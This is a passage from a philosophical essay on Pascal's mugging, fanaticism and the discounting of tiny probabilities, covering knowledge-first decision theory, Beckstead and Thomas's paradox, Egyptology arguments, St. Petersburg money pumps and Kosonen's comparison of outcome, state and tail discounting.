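Nobody at Berkeley discussed the countless other ways a bomb could conceivably end the world. Teller's suggestion stood out because known physics pointed to it. In *Privileging The Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky and Vladimir_Nesov describe people considering a hypothesis that nothing points to. In their example, the police in Largeville, a town of a million people, are investigating a stabbing with almost no clues. A detective admits he has no idea who did it, then proposes that they consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass.

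Suppose a detective looking for a killer in a town of a million people suspects a resident named Snodgrass but has no evidence against him. Raising one resident out of a million to even odds takes about 20 bits of evidence. Without any, an hour questioning Snodgrass has the same one-in-a-million chance of finding the killer as an hour questioning anyone else. The police would do better to ask a question that divides the whole town, such as who was near the alley where the murder happened. Twenty independent questions that each halved the list of suspects would leave about one name.

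The mistake tends to grow once the police start investigating Snodgrass. Suppose they discover that he has no alibi. If half the town has none either, the probability that he is guilty has risen only from one in a million to one in 500,000, but detectives who have looked at nobody else may feel that they are building a case. This is a human weakness and not an error of logic, since a perfect reasoner could consider Snodgrass and update correctly, but even a perfect reasoner would have wasted time investigating him.

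An anonymous telephone call naming Snodgrass would be evidence against him. Suppose one such caller in 100 knows who the killer is, and the rest pick names at random from the town directory. A random caller is very unlikely to have picked this particular name, as with the newspaper that prints a lottery number, so the call raises the probability that Snodgrass is the killer to about 1%. The detective's suggestion doesn't raise it, because he would have named someone whether or not he knew anything.

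Besides evidence, ease of checking and high stakes can justify special attention to a hypothesis. If Snodgrass happens to be standing at the front desk, by the ranking rule the police should ask where he was that night, because asking takes only a minute. High stakes don't help to choose between invented catastrophes, though, because anyone can make up another story like the mugger's with a larger number in it.

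### Leaving out what one believes false

Estimating the value of thousands of inquiries is a lot of work, so people need a way to leave most possibilities off the list. Usually they just believe that those possibilities are false. Julia Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (2019) examines the view that outright beliefs serve this purpose by letting a thinker with limited capacity ignore small chances of error. Ana gives her boiler a 99.99% chance of being sound. She takes its soundness for granted when she plans dinner, but she can't when she decides whether to buy an alarm, because that decision depends on the 0.01% chance that the boiler is faulty.

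Staffel sees a problem with how people move between such settings. A procedure that kept all of Ana's beliefs and probabilities consistent as she switched would be about as complicated as the reasoning her beliefs were supposed to spare her. Simpler procedures can leave her beliefs and probabilities inconsistent.

Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, similarly argues that the decision at hand can change which beliefs and preferences are rational, since a person must first work out which possibilities are relevant to that decision. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, consider the problem that even mundane choices may greatly affect the distant future, often in ways that nobody can foresee. They look for a solution by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person decides, from substantive rationality, which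 concerns what she chooses. A rule of thumb can be a sensible way to decide even if it leaves out something important.

This explains why Pascal may ignore the possibility of Operators from the Seventh Dimension when he buys bread. It helps less when the mugger asks for his wallet, because that choice depends on the very possibility his belief would let him ignore. To show that he can safely ignore it, Pascal would first have to compare its stakes with its probability, and that comparison is what led him to hand over the wallet.

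The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961, raises a further problem. In a lottery with 14 million tickets and one guaranteed winner, each ticket is so likely to lose that it seems reasonable to believe it will. But someone who believes this of every ticket, and accepts whatever follows from her beliefs taken together, must believe that no ticket will win, even though she knows one will. Suppose she owned all 14 million tickets, and believing that a ticket will lose entitled her to ignore its chance of winning. She would then sell the tickets one by one for a cent each, giving up a guaranteed jackpot for $140,000.

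The same thing can happen to an engineer who dismisses possible faults one at a time. If a machine has 1,000 parts, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, she may reasonably believe that any particular part will hold. But the chance that at least one fails is 63%.

### Leaving out what one knows to be false

A common response to the paradox is that a high probability is not enough for knowledge. Before the draw, a ticket-holder doesn't seem to *know* that her ticket will lose, although the odds against winning are 14 million to one. The next day she reads the winning number in the newspaper and does seem to know it, although the newspaper is wrong once in 1,000 draws.

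Knowledge-first decision theory uses this difference. *A note on knowledge-first decision theory and practical adequacy* explains that the theory combines Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows with the traditional rule that she should consider every state of the world compatible with her evidence. Under the theory, she should therefore consider all and only the states compatible with what she knows.

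Hong's *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024) applies the theory to the St. Petersburg game. In the usual version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. If the player knows that heads will come up within 40 tosses, the game is worth only about $40. Hong regards this as a well-motivated reason to discount small probabilities. Unlike a numerical cut-off, it depends on what the player knows and not only on how small the probability is.

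On this theory, Pascal can keep his wallet if he knows that the mugger has no magic powers. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, grants that this is plausible. A hypothesis like the mugger's usually explains the facts much less well than the ordinary hypothesis that he is lying. The theory is also less rigid than assigning a prior of zero, because new evidence can destroy knowledge. If the mugger tore open the sky, Pascal would presumably no longer know that the mugger was a fraud, and he would have to include the possibility of magic in his calculation again.

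Until then, however, the theory gives Pascal no reason to pay even a penny for a test. If he has left out every state in which the mugger has powers, he expects no result to change his decision. *A note on knowledge-first decision theory and practical adequacy* points out that if people can gain knowledge by induction, the theory also tells them to leave out whatever they have ruled out that way. A driver, for example, may know from long experience that her brakes work. The theory would then imply that even a cheap inspection is worth nothing to her, which is absurd.

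Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle. Someone who knows that a claim is false can infer that any evidence for it is misleading, and may resolve to disregard whatever evidence turns up. The usual answer, due to Gilbert Harman, is that strong enough contrary evidence would take away her knowledge and with it her grounds for the resolution. This explains why she shouldn't disregard such evidence if she comes across it by accident, but it gives her no reason to look for any.

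High stakes also cause trouble. Most people know what they ate for breakfast, but few would bet their house on it to win a penny. The philosopher Brian Weatherson, who examines in his chapter *Knowledge* what makes a decision table represent someone's choice correctly, is among those who hold that what a person knows depends partly on what is at stake. On this view, the driver may know that her brakes work when she is choosing a radio station, but not when she is deciding whether to have them inspected. The view handles the brakes and the breakfast well, but it helps the mugger. If higher stakes can take away knowledge, he can keep promising more until Pascal no longer knows that the mugger is lying.

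It is also unclear why knowledge should enter decisions in exactly this way. Goldschmidt notes in *Foundations for knowledge-based decision theories* that supporters of these theories appeal to the principle that people should act only on reasons they know, but that nobody had formally derived the theories from it. He proposes his own foundations. Rich (2021) suggests that someone who takes the principle seriously may need a decision theory other than expected utility.

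Baker doubts that the theory can help with moral claims, even if it works against the mugger. Suppose that a person divides her confidence among several moral theories and weights each by its probability and by how much is at stake according to it. A theory with high enough stakes then dominates her decisions, just as the mugger's claim dominated Pascal's. To exclude such theories, she would have to know that all of them are false. But for any moral theory, Baker can describe another that recommends the same actions for the same reasons, except that on this second theory they matter a million times more. The two are equally simple and explain equally much, so the person has little besides intuition for judging which is true.

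He adds an argument from margins of error. Someone who glances into a hall containing exactly fifty people doesn't know that it holds at least fifty, since she would have believed this even if there had been forty-nine. Likewise, someone who rejects a theory because its stakes are just high enough to count as fanatical would also have rejected one with slightly lower stakes. The argument shows only that she can't rule out theories near the boundary. She might still know that far more extreme ones are false, which would at least limit what she could be required to do on the basis of a theory.

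A further difficulty arises because nobody can know something false. Suppose the mugger is a fraud in one alley and a real Operator in another, and Pascal can't tell from anything he sees, hears or remembers which alley he is in. He may know in the first alley that the mugger has no powers, but he can't know it in the second, however sure he feels. So in the second alley the theory requires him to count the possibility and, by his own figures, to hand over the wallet.

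## What follows if no probability is too small to count?

Bostrom's Pascal gives up his wallet whenever he counts the mugger's claim at all. Perhaps he is right, and a large enough prize justifies a sacrifice at any odds. The exact statement of this thesis, fanaticism, is:

For any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite good y such that getting y with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting x for certain.

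The matching thesis about losses is that, for any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, some finite loss y is so bad that it is better to suffer x for certain than to face y with probability p.

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bednets that are certain to save one person from dying of malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research might let an enormous number of blissful lives exist, but the chance that her donation makes the difference could be one in 10^100. If fanaticism is true, some finite number of lives is large enough to make the research the better choice, even though her donation will almost certainly achieve nothing and the person the bednets would have saved will die.

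Someone can be a fanatic without calculating as Pascal does. Suppose a cautious donor maximises the expected square root of the number of lives saved. She would not give up one certain life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion, because a millionth of the square root of a billion is only about 0.03. But she would give it up for the same chance of saving more than a trillion. With any unbounded utility function, a large enough prize justifies such a trade.

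The definition also holds the probability fixed while the prize grows. Someone can therefore accept fanaticism and still refuse the mugger, if her probability that he will keep his promise falls as fast as the prize grows.

### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) begin *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with a dying woman to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers her 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

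| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | about 1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Within an hour she has made 50,000 trades with the devil, and she dies that night. Each trade looked excellent because it multiplied her expected years of life by 9.99, but over all of them she gave up a guaranteed year for a negligible chance of a longer life.

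Beckstead and Thomas use the story to show that any theory of how good uncertain prospects are must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same thesis as fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** However strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there is some prize, and some slight drop in the chance of getting it, that no larger prize could make up for.
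- **Non-transitivity.** Some option A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To see why, suppose that timidity is false. On some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the prize then always makes up for a slight drop in probability. Enough slight drops will reduce certainty to any probability above zero. For example, if each drop is 0.1% of the current probability, 36,823 drops bring it below the one in 10 quadrillion that Pascal assigns to the mugger's claim. If the prize grows enough at each step, each ticket is better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is also better than the first, which is recklessness.

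Giving up transitivity can cost a person money. Suppose the woman prefers each new ticket to the one before, but prefers her original ticket to the last. The devil can lead her through all 50,000 trades, sell her the original ticket back for a penny, and start again. This is a money pump, a series of choices that each fit a person's preferences but together leave her worse off than an available alternative.

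Timidity looks odd too. If the woman stops trading when her chance is just above one in a million, she must refuse a ticket with a chance just below that, even if it offers 3^^^3 times as many years. The most natural justification is that value has a ceiling, so further years add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that this is true of happy years and find it even less plausible for suffering, since many earlier years of misery don't seem to make another one matter less.

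Wilkinson raises another problem for timidity. Suppose someone would not give up saving 1,000 people for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large, but would give up saving one person for certain if the same chance could save enough people. If we multiply all the stakes in the second choice by 1,000, her preference changes, although the probabilities and the ratio between the stakes stay the same. Someone who believes in a ceiling can accept this, because larger stakes bring outcomes closer to the ceiling.

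She could also avoid the change by never giving up a certain benefit, however small, for such a chance. But if her preferences are transitive, there must then be two probabilities, as close together as we like, for which she never prefers a vast benefit at the lower probability to a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

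These studies are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1% risk is nothing. But suppose someone refuses to trade a certain, splendid future for all life on Earth for a gamble with one chance in 10^100 of a better future and near-certain extinction otherwise. The studies are a weaker reason to distrust her judgment, because she may understand how small that chance is. Yet it also seems foolish to refuse the devil's next ticket, and if "better than" is transitive, these intuitions can't all be right.

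### Lives that the choice cannot affect

Other arguments for fanaticism rely on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a lottery with a 1/3 chance of $2 and a 1/3 chance of $1 dominates one with a 1/2 chance of $1. The first lottery is more likely to pay at least $1 (2/3 against 1/2) and more likely to pay at least $2 (1/3 against 0). Most decision theorists agree that one should prefer an option that dominates, even if they reject expected value. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes dominance as a general decision theory.

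Dominance alone does not decide between a safe bet and a long shot, because the safe bet is more likely to do some good and the long shot is more likely to do a great deal. This can change when we include people whom the choice cannot affect. The table below is modelled on a construction in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021). The safe bet saves one life, and the long shot has a 28% chance of saving five. The draw that decides the long shot also determines how many happy people live in a distant galaxy.

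| | 28% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe bet and galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Long shot and galaxy | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both totals range from one to five, but the long shot makes a total of five more likely and a total of one less likely, so it dominates. If the galaxy should make no difference to the choice, the long shot must also be better when we leave the galaxy out. The probability can be as small as we like if the table has enough columns. With a million columns in place of the four on the right, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 lives dominates saving one life in the same way.

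Russell calls the principle that distant, unaffected lives make no difference *separability*. Someone who rejects fanaticism has to reject either separability or dominance. Without separability, what we should choose can depend on remote events, a strange result that Beckstead and Thomas count among the drawbacks of timidity.

In the table, the galaxy and the long shot depend on the same draw. Wilkinson's Egyptology argument doesn't require that link. It is named after an old objection to the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average happiness among everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether a couple should have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

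Suppose that a donor would rather save one life for certain than have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving any number of lives. She cares about the total value of the world, and she doesn't know how good life was in ancient Egypt. The safe option brings the world up to a given total if the world would otherwise fall short by one life or less. The long shot does so if it pays off and saves enough lives to cover the shortfall, however large. If she is uncertain enough about Egypt, a shortfall of one life or less is very improbable, and the long shot is more likely to bring the world up to that total.

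For example, her uncertainty might follow a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has much fatter tails. Suppose half the probability lies within 1,000 lives of her middle estimate. The safe bet raises the chance of reaching that estimate by about 0.03 percentage points, and a long shot with a vast enough prize raises it by about 0.05. The long shot also gives a better chance of reaching every other total, so it dominates the safe bet.

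The donor must therefore choose the long shot because she is unsure how the ancient Egyptians lived, even though her choice cannot affect them. If she knew exactly how they had lived, she would refuse the same long shot. This conclusion depends on the principle that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome never changes her preference, which Wilkinson calls *background independence*. If she rejects that principle, her choices can depend on what happened in Egypt, and she may need to research Egyptian history before choosing.

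The argument depends on the fat tails, because with a bell curve the safe bet would still be more likely to reach very low totals. They are also unrealistic for Egypt, since a Cauchy distribution puts no limit on how much misery there might have been. Wilkinson accepts that a person may know enough about Egypt to avoid the problem, but the argument works just as well with a larger and less familiar part of the universe.

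His Indology argument replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists still have much to learn, and supposes that years of research would tell the donor exactly how good life there was. She knows from background independence that she would not prefer the long shot after the research, whatever it revealed. Until then, dominance requires her to prefer it. Wilkinson thinks it deeply irrational to keep a preference while knowing that one would lose it whatever one learned, and he finds fanaticism less absurd. A fanatic can avoid this conflict by preferring the long shot both before and after the research.

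### Giving everyone the same chance

Tarsney sets out, but does not accept, another argument for fanaticism. It starts from Anteriority, the principle that two options are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same lives.

Suppose we can have a good outcome for certain. The alternative is a bad outcome plus one of a million separate groups of possible people, chosen by drawing one of a million balls. Each group is so large and so happy that adding it would make the bad outcome better than the good one. Whichever ball is drawn, the result is better than the good outcome, so the draw is better than having the good outcome for certain.

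In a second version of the draw, all the groups exist if ball number one comes up, and none of them exist otherwise. Each possible person still has a one-in-a-million chance of the same happy life. By Anteriority, the new draw is exactly as good as the old one, so it is also better than the certain good outcome. But the new draw has only a one-in-a-million chance of improving on the bad outcome. With more groups, the same reasoning applies to any smaller probability.

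Tarsney rejects Anteriority, partly because it requires us to identify the same person across possible worlds, and he doubts that there is any morally important fact about this. He also gives a counterexample in which a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build one of two spacecraft to take a few people to another star. Each design works under only one of two equally probable physical theories. The universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations if the first theory is true, but humanity is probably alone if the second is true.

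The choice of design doesn't change anyone's chances, so Anteriority implies that the designs are equally good. But it seems reasonable to prefer the one that works if humanity is alone, since intelligent life would then almost certainly survive somewhere. Someone who agrees can prefer the first draw, which is sure to give a good result, to the second, which almost certainly won't. Fanatics who rely on this argument have to call such a preference a mistake.

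### A game better than all its prizes

The best-known problem for fanaticism is the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each tails. The expected payoff is infinite, so someone who maximises expected money should pay any finite price to play, even though she has a 511 in 512 chance of winning $512 or less.

The traditional answer is that extra dollars matter less to a person the more she has. If each doubling of the prize adds the same amount of utility, the game is worth only as much as a guaranteed $4. But the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that the same problem arises for any unbounded utility function, because we can raise the prizes so that their *utilities* are 2, 4, 8 and so on.

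If fanaticism is true, we can construct a game of this kind even for people who don't maximise expected utility. Let the first prize be one happy day. Fanaticism implies that there is a second prize so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain. Similarly, there is a third prize whose 1/4 chance is better than the second for certain, a fourth whose 1/8 chance is better than the third for certain, and so on without end. For someone who values days as Pascal does, the first five prizes could be 1, 3, 13, 105 and 1,681 days. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and gets the first prize if that happens on the first toss, the second prize if it happens on the second, and so on.

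The game has a 1/2 chance of paying the second prize or something better, so it dominates a 1/2 chance of the second prize alone, which is already better than the first prize for certain. It also has a 1/4 chance of paying the third prize or something better, which makes it better than the second prize for certain. The same reasoning applies to every prize, so the game is better than any prize it can pay, and a fanatic would give back any number of days she had won for another turn.

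### The blue coin and the green coin

This preference makes fanatics vulnerable to a money pump. Tarsney's version uses two fair coins, one blue and one green, and three tickets whose prizes come from the sequence above. The green coin determines the green ticket's prize, and the blue coin determines the prizes of the other two.

| First heads | Chance | Green ticket | Blue ticket | Blue-plus ticket |
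|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st toss | 1/2 | 1 day | 3 days | 13 days |
| 2nd toss | 1/4 | 3 days | 13 days | 105 days |
| 3rd toss | 1/8 | 13 days | 105 days | 1,681 days |
| 4th toss | 1/16 | 105 days | 1,681 days | 53,793 days |

The player first chooses between the blue ticket and the blue-plus ticket. If she takes the blue ticket, she keeps whatever it pays. If she takes blue-plus, she sees how the blue coin lands and can then exchange her prize for a green ticket before anyone tosses the green coin.

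Suppose she takes blue-plus and wins 13 days. The green ticket is better than any prize blue-plus can give, so she will exchange her 13 days for it. She will do the same if she wins 105 days, 1,681 days or any other prize. She can therefore be certain, before she chooses, that taking blue-plus will leave her with the green ticket. The blue ticket is better than the green one, because it offers the same chances of higher prizes, so she takes the blue ticket.

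If the blue coin lands heads on the first toss, she gets 3 days. If she had taken blue-plus and kept her prize, she would have got 13. That would have been better for her however the coin landed, and she knew this when she chose.

A fanatic might reply that she should decide at the start to take blue-plus and keep her prize, and stick to that plan. Plans often help people resist temptation, but this one would require her to act against a preference that she considers rational even as she makes the choice. It is hard to see why her earlier decision should override that preference.

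Alternatively, she can accept the loss and deny that it makes her irrational. She would like to bind her future self to keep the blue-plus prize, but she can't, and perhaps no rational person can avoid every such loss when there are infinitely many possibilities. Tarsney thinks this is the fanatic's best reply, though he still considers the money pump a strong argument against fanaticism. The problem depends on there being no limit on the number of tosses. If each coin were tossed at most 100 times, someone who maximised expected days would take blue-plus, because she would keep the largest prizes if she won them.

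### Premises that contradict each other

The two coins also undermine the Indology argument. A fanatic prefers the blue ticket to the green one, yet she knows that once the blue coin lands, she will prefer the green ticket to whatever the blue one pays. The unfanatical donor was criticized in the Indology argument for the same kind of preference, one that any possible answer would remove. Russell proves that stochastic dominance and the principle behind that criticism together imply that fanaticism is false. Both are premises of the Indology argument for fanaticism, so its premises cannot all be true.

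Separability has a similar problem. Suppose game W creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, with the same chances as the St. Petersburg game. Games X and Y have the same chances as W, but each possible outcome has one life fewer, giving 1, 3, 7 and so on. W dominates both. Separability then implies that playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there. But a second coin can link the games so that both pairs always create the same total number of lives.

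| Second coin | First heads in W | W here + W there | X here + Y there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1st toss | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Heads | 2nd toss | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| Tails | 1st toss | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Tails | 2nd toss | 4 + 4 = 8 | 7 + 1 = 8 |

The pattern continues for longer games. X and Y each still have a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of creating three, and so on. If only the number of happy lives matters, dominance and separability therefore imply that one combination is better than another that is certain to create just as many lives. Anteriority leads to a similar contradiction when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

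A fanatic can respond by restricting these principles to finite cases. Russell's argument about the distant galaxy needs only finitely many columns, and he notes that separability restricted in this way is consistent with dominance. The restriction is not absurd, because many truths about finite collections fail for infinite ones. For example, no finite collection can be matched one to one with only part of itself, but we can match all the whole numbers with the even ones.

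Russell, however, sees no clear reason to accept the limited principle but reject the general one. If distant lives are irrelevant because our choices don't affect them, they should be just as irrelevant when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) replies that the premises of an Egyptology argument can be justified despite Russell's objections, and that the argument is still compelling.

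Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he finds every consistent position strange. For example, someone who rejects fanaticism but keeps full separability must deny that enough good in one place can always make up for a loss in another. On one such view, each galaxy has its own ceiling of value, so once a distant galaxy contains enough happy people, adding more could never make up for the loss of many happy lives in ours. If she instead puts a single ceiling on the value of the whole universe, distant lives can make up for nearby ones, but she may have to find out how the ancient Egyptians lived before she can choose between a safe bet and a long shot.

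## Can probabilities below a threshold simply be dropped?

Someone who rejects fanaticism but doesn't want to cap the value of happy lives can adopt small-probability discounting, which means leaving the least likely possibilities out of her decisions. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 and added that the remark "merits to be well examined" (quoted in Kosonen).

### From Bernoulli to Monton

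Later writers proposed specific thresholds. The naturalist Buffon set his at 1 in 10,000, and the mathematician Condorcet set his at 1 in 144,768. Émile Borel, a founder of modern probability theory, suggested 1 in a million for decisions in an individual's life, 10^-15 for events that concern the whole human race, and 10^-50 for events on the scale of the universe.

The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), with a cut-off of about one in 2 quadrillion. Each cut-off implies a fair price for the St. Petersburg game, since every possible game length with a probability above the cut-off adds about $1 to the expected payout.

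| | Cut-off | Reason | Price of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within a day | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Nobody loses sleep over the difference between the daily risks of death at 37 and at 47 | $17 |
| Borel | 1 in 1 million | A Parisian ignores the daily risk of dying in traffic | $19 |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | A fair coin won't land tails 50 times in a row | $50 |

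The argument from what sensible people ignore is weaker than it looks. A daily risk of death of 1 in 10,000 gives Buffon's man a 3.6% chance of dying within the year, and many sensible people buy life insurance against that.

Monton's main argument is that people who maximise expected utility can "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door", as both the mugger and the St. Petersburg game show. A fanatic can accept this and reply that the small chance of a huge payoff was worth the sacrifice. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* raises a stronger objection. Nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible, so a fanatic should in practice spend her life pursuing tiny increases in the probability of getting it.

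In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), Smith defends a milder version, in which a rational person may drop small probabilities but doesn't have to. According to Kosonen, Smith lets the cut-off differ between situations and thinks it might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes.

One of his aims is to make sense of the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game in which wins alternate with losses. The possible outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. They add up to about 0.69 in that order, but adding them in a different order can produce any total. If the player drops the improbable outcomes, only finitely many remain, and their sum is the same in any order.

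### Outcomes, states and tails

A discounter has to decide what she is dropping the small probabilities *of*. Kosonen works through the main possibilities:

- **Outcome discounting** drops every outcome whose total probability is below the cut-off.
- **State discounting** drops every state of the world whose probability is below the cut-off, whatever outcome it leads to.
- **Tail discounting** lines up an option's outcomes from worst to best and trims a slice of probability, equal to the cut-off, from each end.

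In each case she scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, and then maximises expected utility as usual.

With Monton's cut-off of one in 2 quadrillion, all three kinds of discounting allow Bostrom's Pascal to keep his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering 1,000 quadrillion happy days. An outcome discounter ignores the outcome of getting that many days. A state discounter ignores the state in which the mugger has the powers he claims and keeps his promise. A tail discounter ignores the best possible results of paying, up to a total probability of one in 2 quadrillion, which covers the whole chance of getting the mugger's reward.

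Monton's cut-off only narrowly protects Pascal. Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the powers exist, which is twice the cut-off. His probability of getting the reward falls below it only because he also thinks a genuine Operator would probably break his word. If he expected an Operator to keep nine promises in ten, that probability would exceed the cut-off and the offer would be worth 900 days to him. A mugger facing someone who ignores such small probabilities would therefore do better to seem more honest than to promise a larger reward.

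### A large risk in small pieces

Suppose the cut-off is 1 in a million, and a boiler has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a deadly leak this year. That is above the cut-off, so the owner takes the risk into account. A plumber then explains that the leak could start at any of 100 joints, each with a 1 in 10 million chance. Each of these probabilities is below the cut-off, so if the owner considers the joints separately, she ignores them all, even though the total chance of a leak is still 1 in 100,000.

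Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that discounting can't avoid depending on how one divides up the possibilities. The obvious remedy is to treat outcomes as the same if the person has no preference between them. Any of the 100 leaks would kill her, so they count as one outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and she should worry about it again.

The remedy fails when the outcomes differ slightly in value. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large N, and pays the player that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, since the player can lose at most a dollar. But each number is a different prize, and if N is large enough, every prize has a probability below the cut-off. An outcome discounter would therefore ignore them all and have no basis for deciding whether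 to play.

She could group prizes of similar size before dropping anything, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends discounting, recommends. It suggests grouping payoffs that are, for example, within a factor of ten of each other. Without a limit like this, she could group an improbable large prize with an equally improbable small one, and the pair would count even though neither does alone. The essay concedes that grouping doesn't work for a lottery of two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times as large as the one before. With a cut-off of one in a million, every prize's probability is too low, and no two prizes are similar enough to group.

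Tail discounting handles the boiler and Pruss's game better because it trims a fixed amount of probability, however finely someone divides it. If the 100 leaks are the worst things that could happen, the owner trims the worst outcomes up to a total probability of one in a million. This removes ten leaks of 1 in 10 million each and leaves the other ninety in her calculation.

### A small risk taken often

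A person who ignores small probabilities can also overlook a large risk that is divided into many small ones. If each of the world's eight billion people ignores a 1 in 10 million risk of death, about 800 of them will die.

Kosonen gives the example of someone who fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is small enough to ignore. The shot therefore seems good for each person, although it will probably hit somebody.

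Driving raises the same difficulty for a single person. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, so driving one mile carries about a two-in-a-billion chance. If the cut-off lay between those figures, a driver who considered the whole journey would wear her seat belt, but one who decided separately for each mile would drive all 500 without it.

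Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem about series of choices in a 2016 reply to Smith. Smith and later Monton answered that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together. The driver should therefore consider her lifetime chance of dying in a crash, which is about 1 in 100. This seems sensible, and Borel may have had a similar thought when he chose a much lower cut-off for humanity than for one Parisian.

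But this answer can also stop Pascal from ignoring the mugger. If he should judge similar offers together, he should ask how likely it is that at least one of the muggers he meets will deliver. If each has an independent one in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering, ten offers are enough to pass Monton's cut-off. Smith and Monton could reply that Pascal can expect to meet only one such mugger in his life, but then his decision would depend on how many he expects to meet.

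Dropping small probabilities also causes trouble when one gamble leads to another. Kosonen imagines someone with a cut-off just below 1% who takes a 1% chance of winning $10, at the risk of losing a cent. If she wins, she can stake the $10 on a 1% chance of $10,000, and if she wins again, she can stake that on a 1% chance of $10 million. Each bet looks good when she reaches it, but together they give her a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million, which she would have ignored if offered it at the start. She can avoid this by looking ahead, but that creates another problem.

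### A ticket that can only help

Suppose someone offers a discounter a free lottery ticket. Her chance of winning $1 million is below her cut-off, so she sees no difference between taking the ticket and leaving it, although it can only help her. Isaacs and other critics have discussed how discounting conflicts in this way with *dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good whatever happens and might turn out better.

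Smith's milder version allows her to take the ticket but also to refuse it, and refusing still seems wrong. Monton suggests adding dominance as a separate rule. He also points out that ordinary expected utility theory has a similar gap, because it assigns no value to a free ticket that pays only if a dart lands *exactly* on the centre line of a board. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the dart has zero probability of landing there, while the lottery ticket has a small chance of winning.

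Another fix is to use the dropped probabilities to break ties. This works for the free ticket but fails in a less obvious case, where Kosonen compares two tickets using a deliberately high cut-off of 3%.

| | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Ticket B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and pays $90 more in the second column, yet an outcome discounter prefers A. The chance of $100 is below 3% on either ticket, so she drops that outcome. A then has a 50 in 99 chance of paying $10 and is worth $5.05, while B has a 49 in 98 chance and is worth $5. B looks worse because she drops the second column when valuing B, which pays $100 there, but keeps it when valuing A, which pays $10.

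Tail discounting gives the right answer here. Trimming the best 3% and the worst 3% of outcomes from each ticket leaves both worth about $5.11, and the tie goes to B because its full expected value is higher.

### Cibinel's dilemma

Tail discounting therefore avoids the objections from division and dominance. But Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise way of dropping small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to conclusions as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences.

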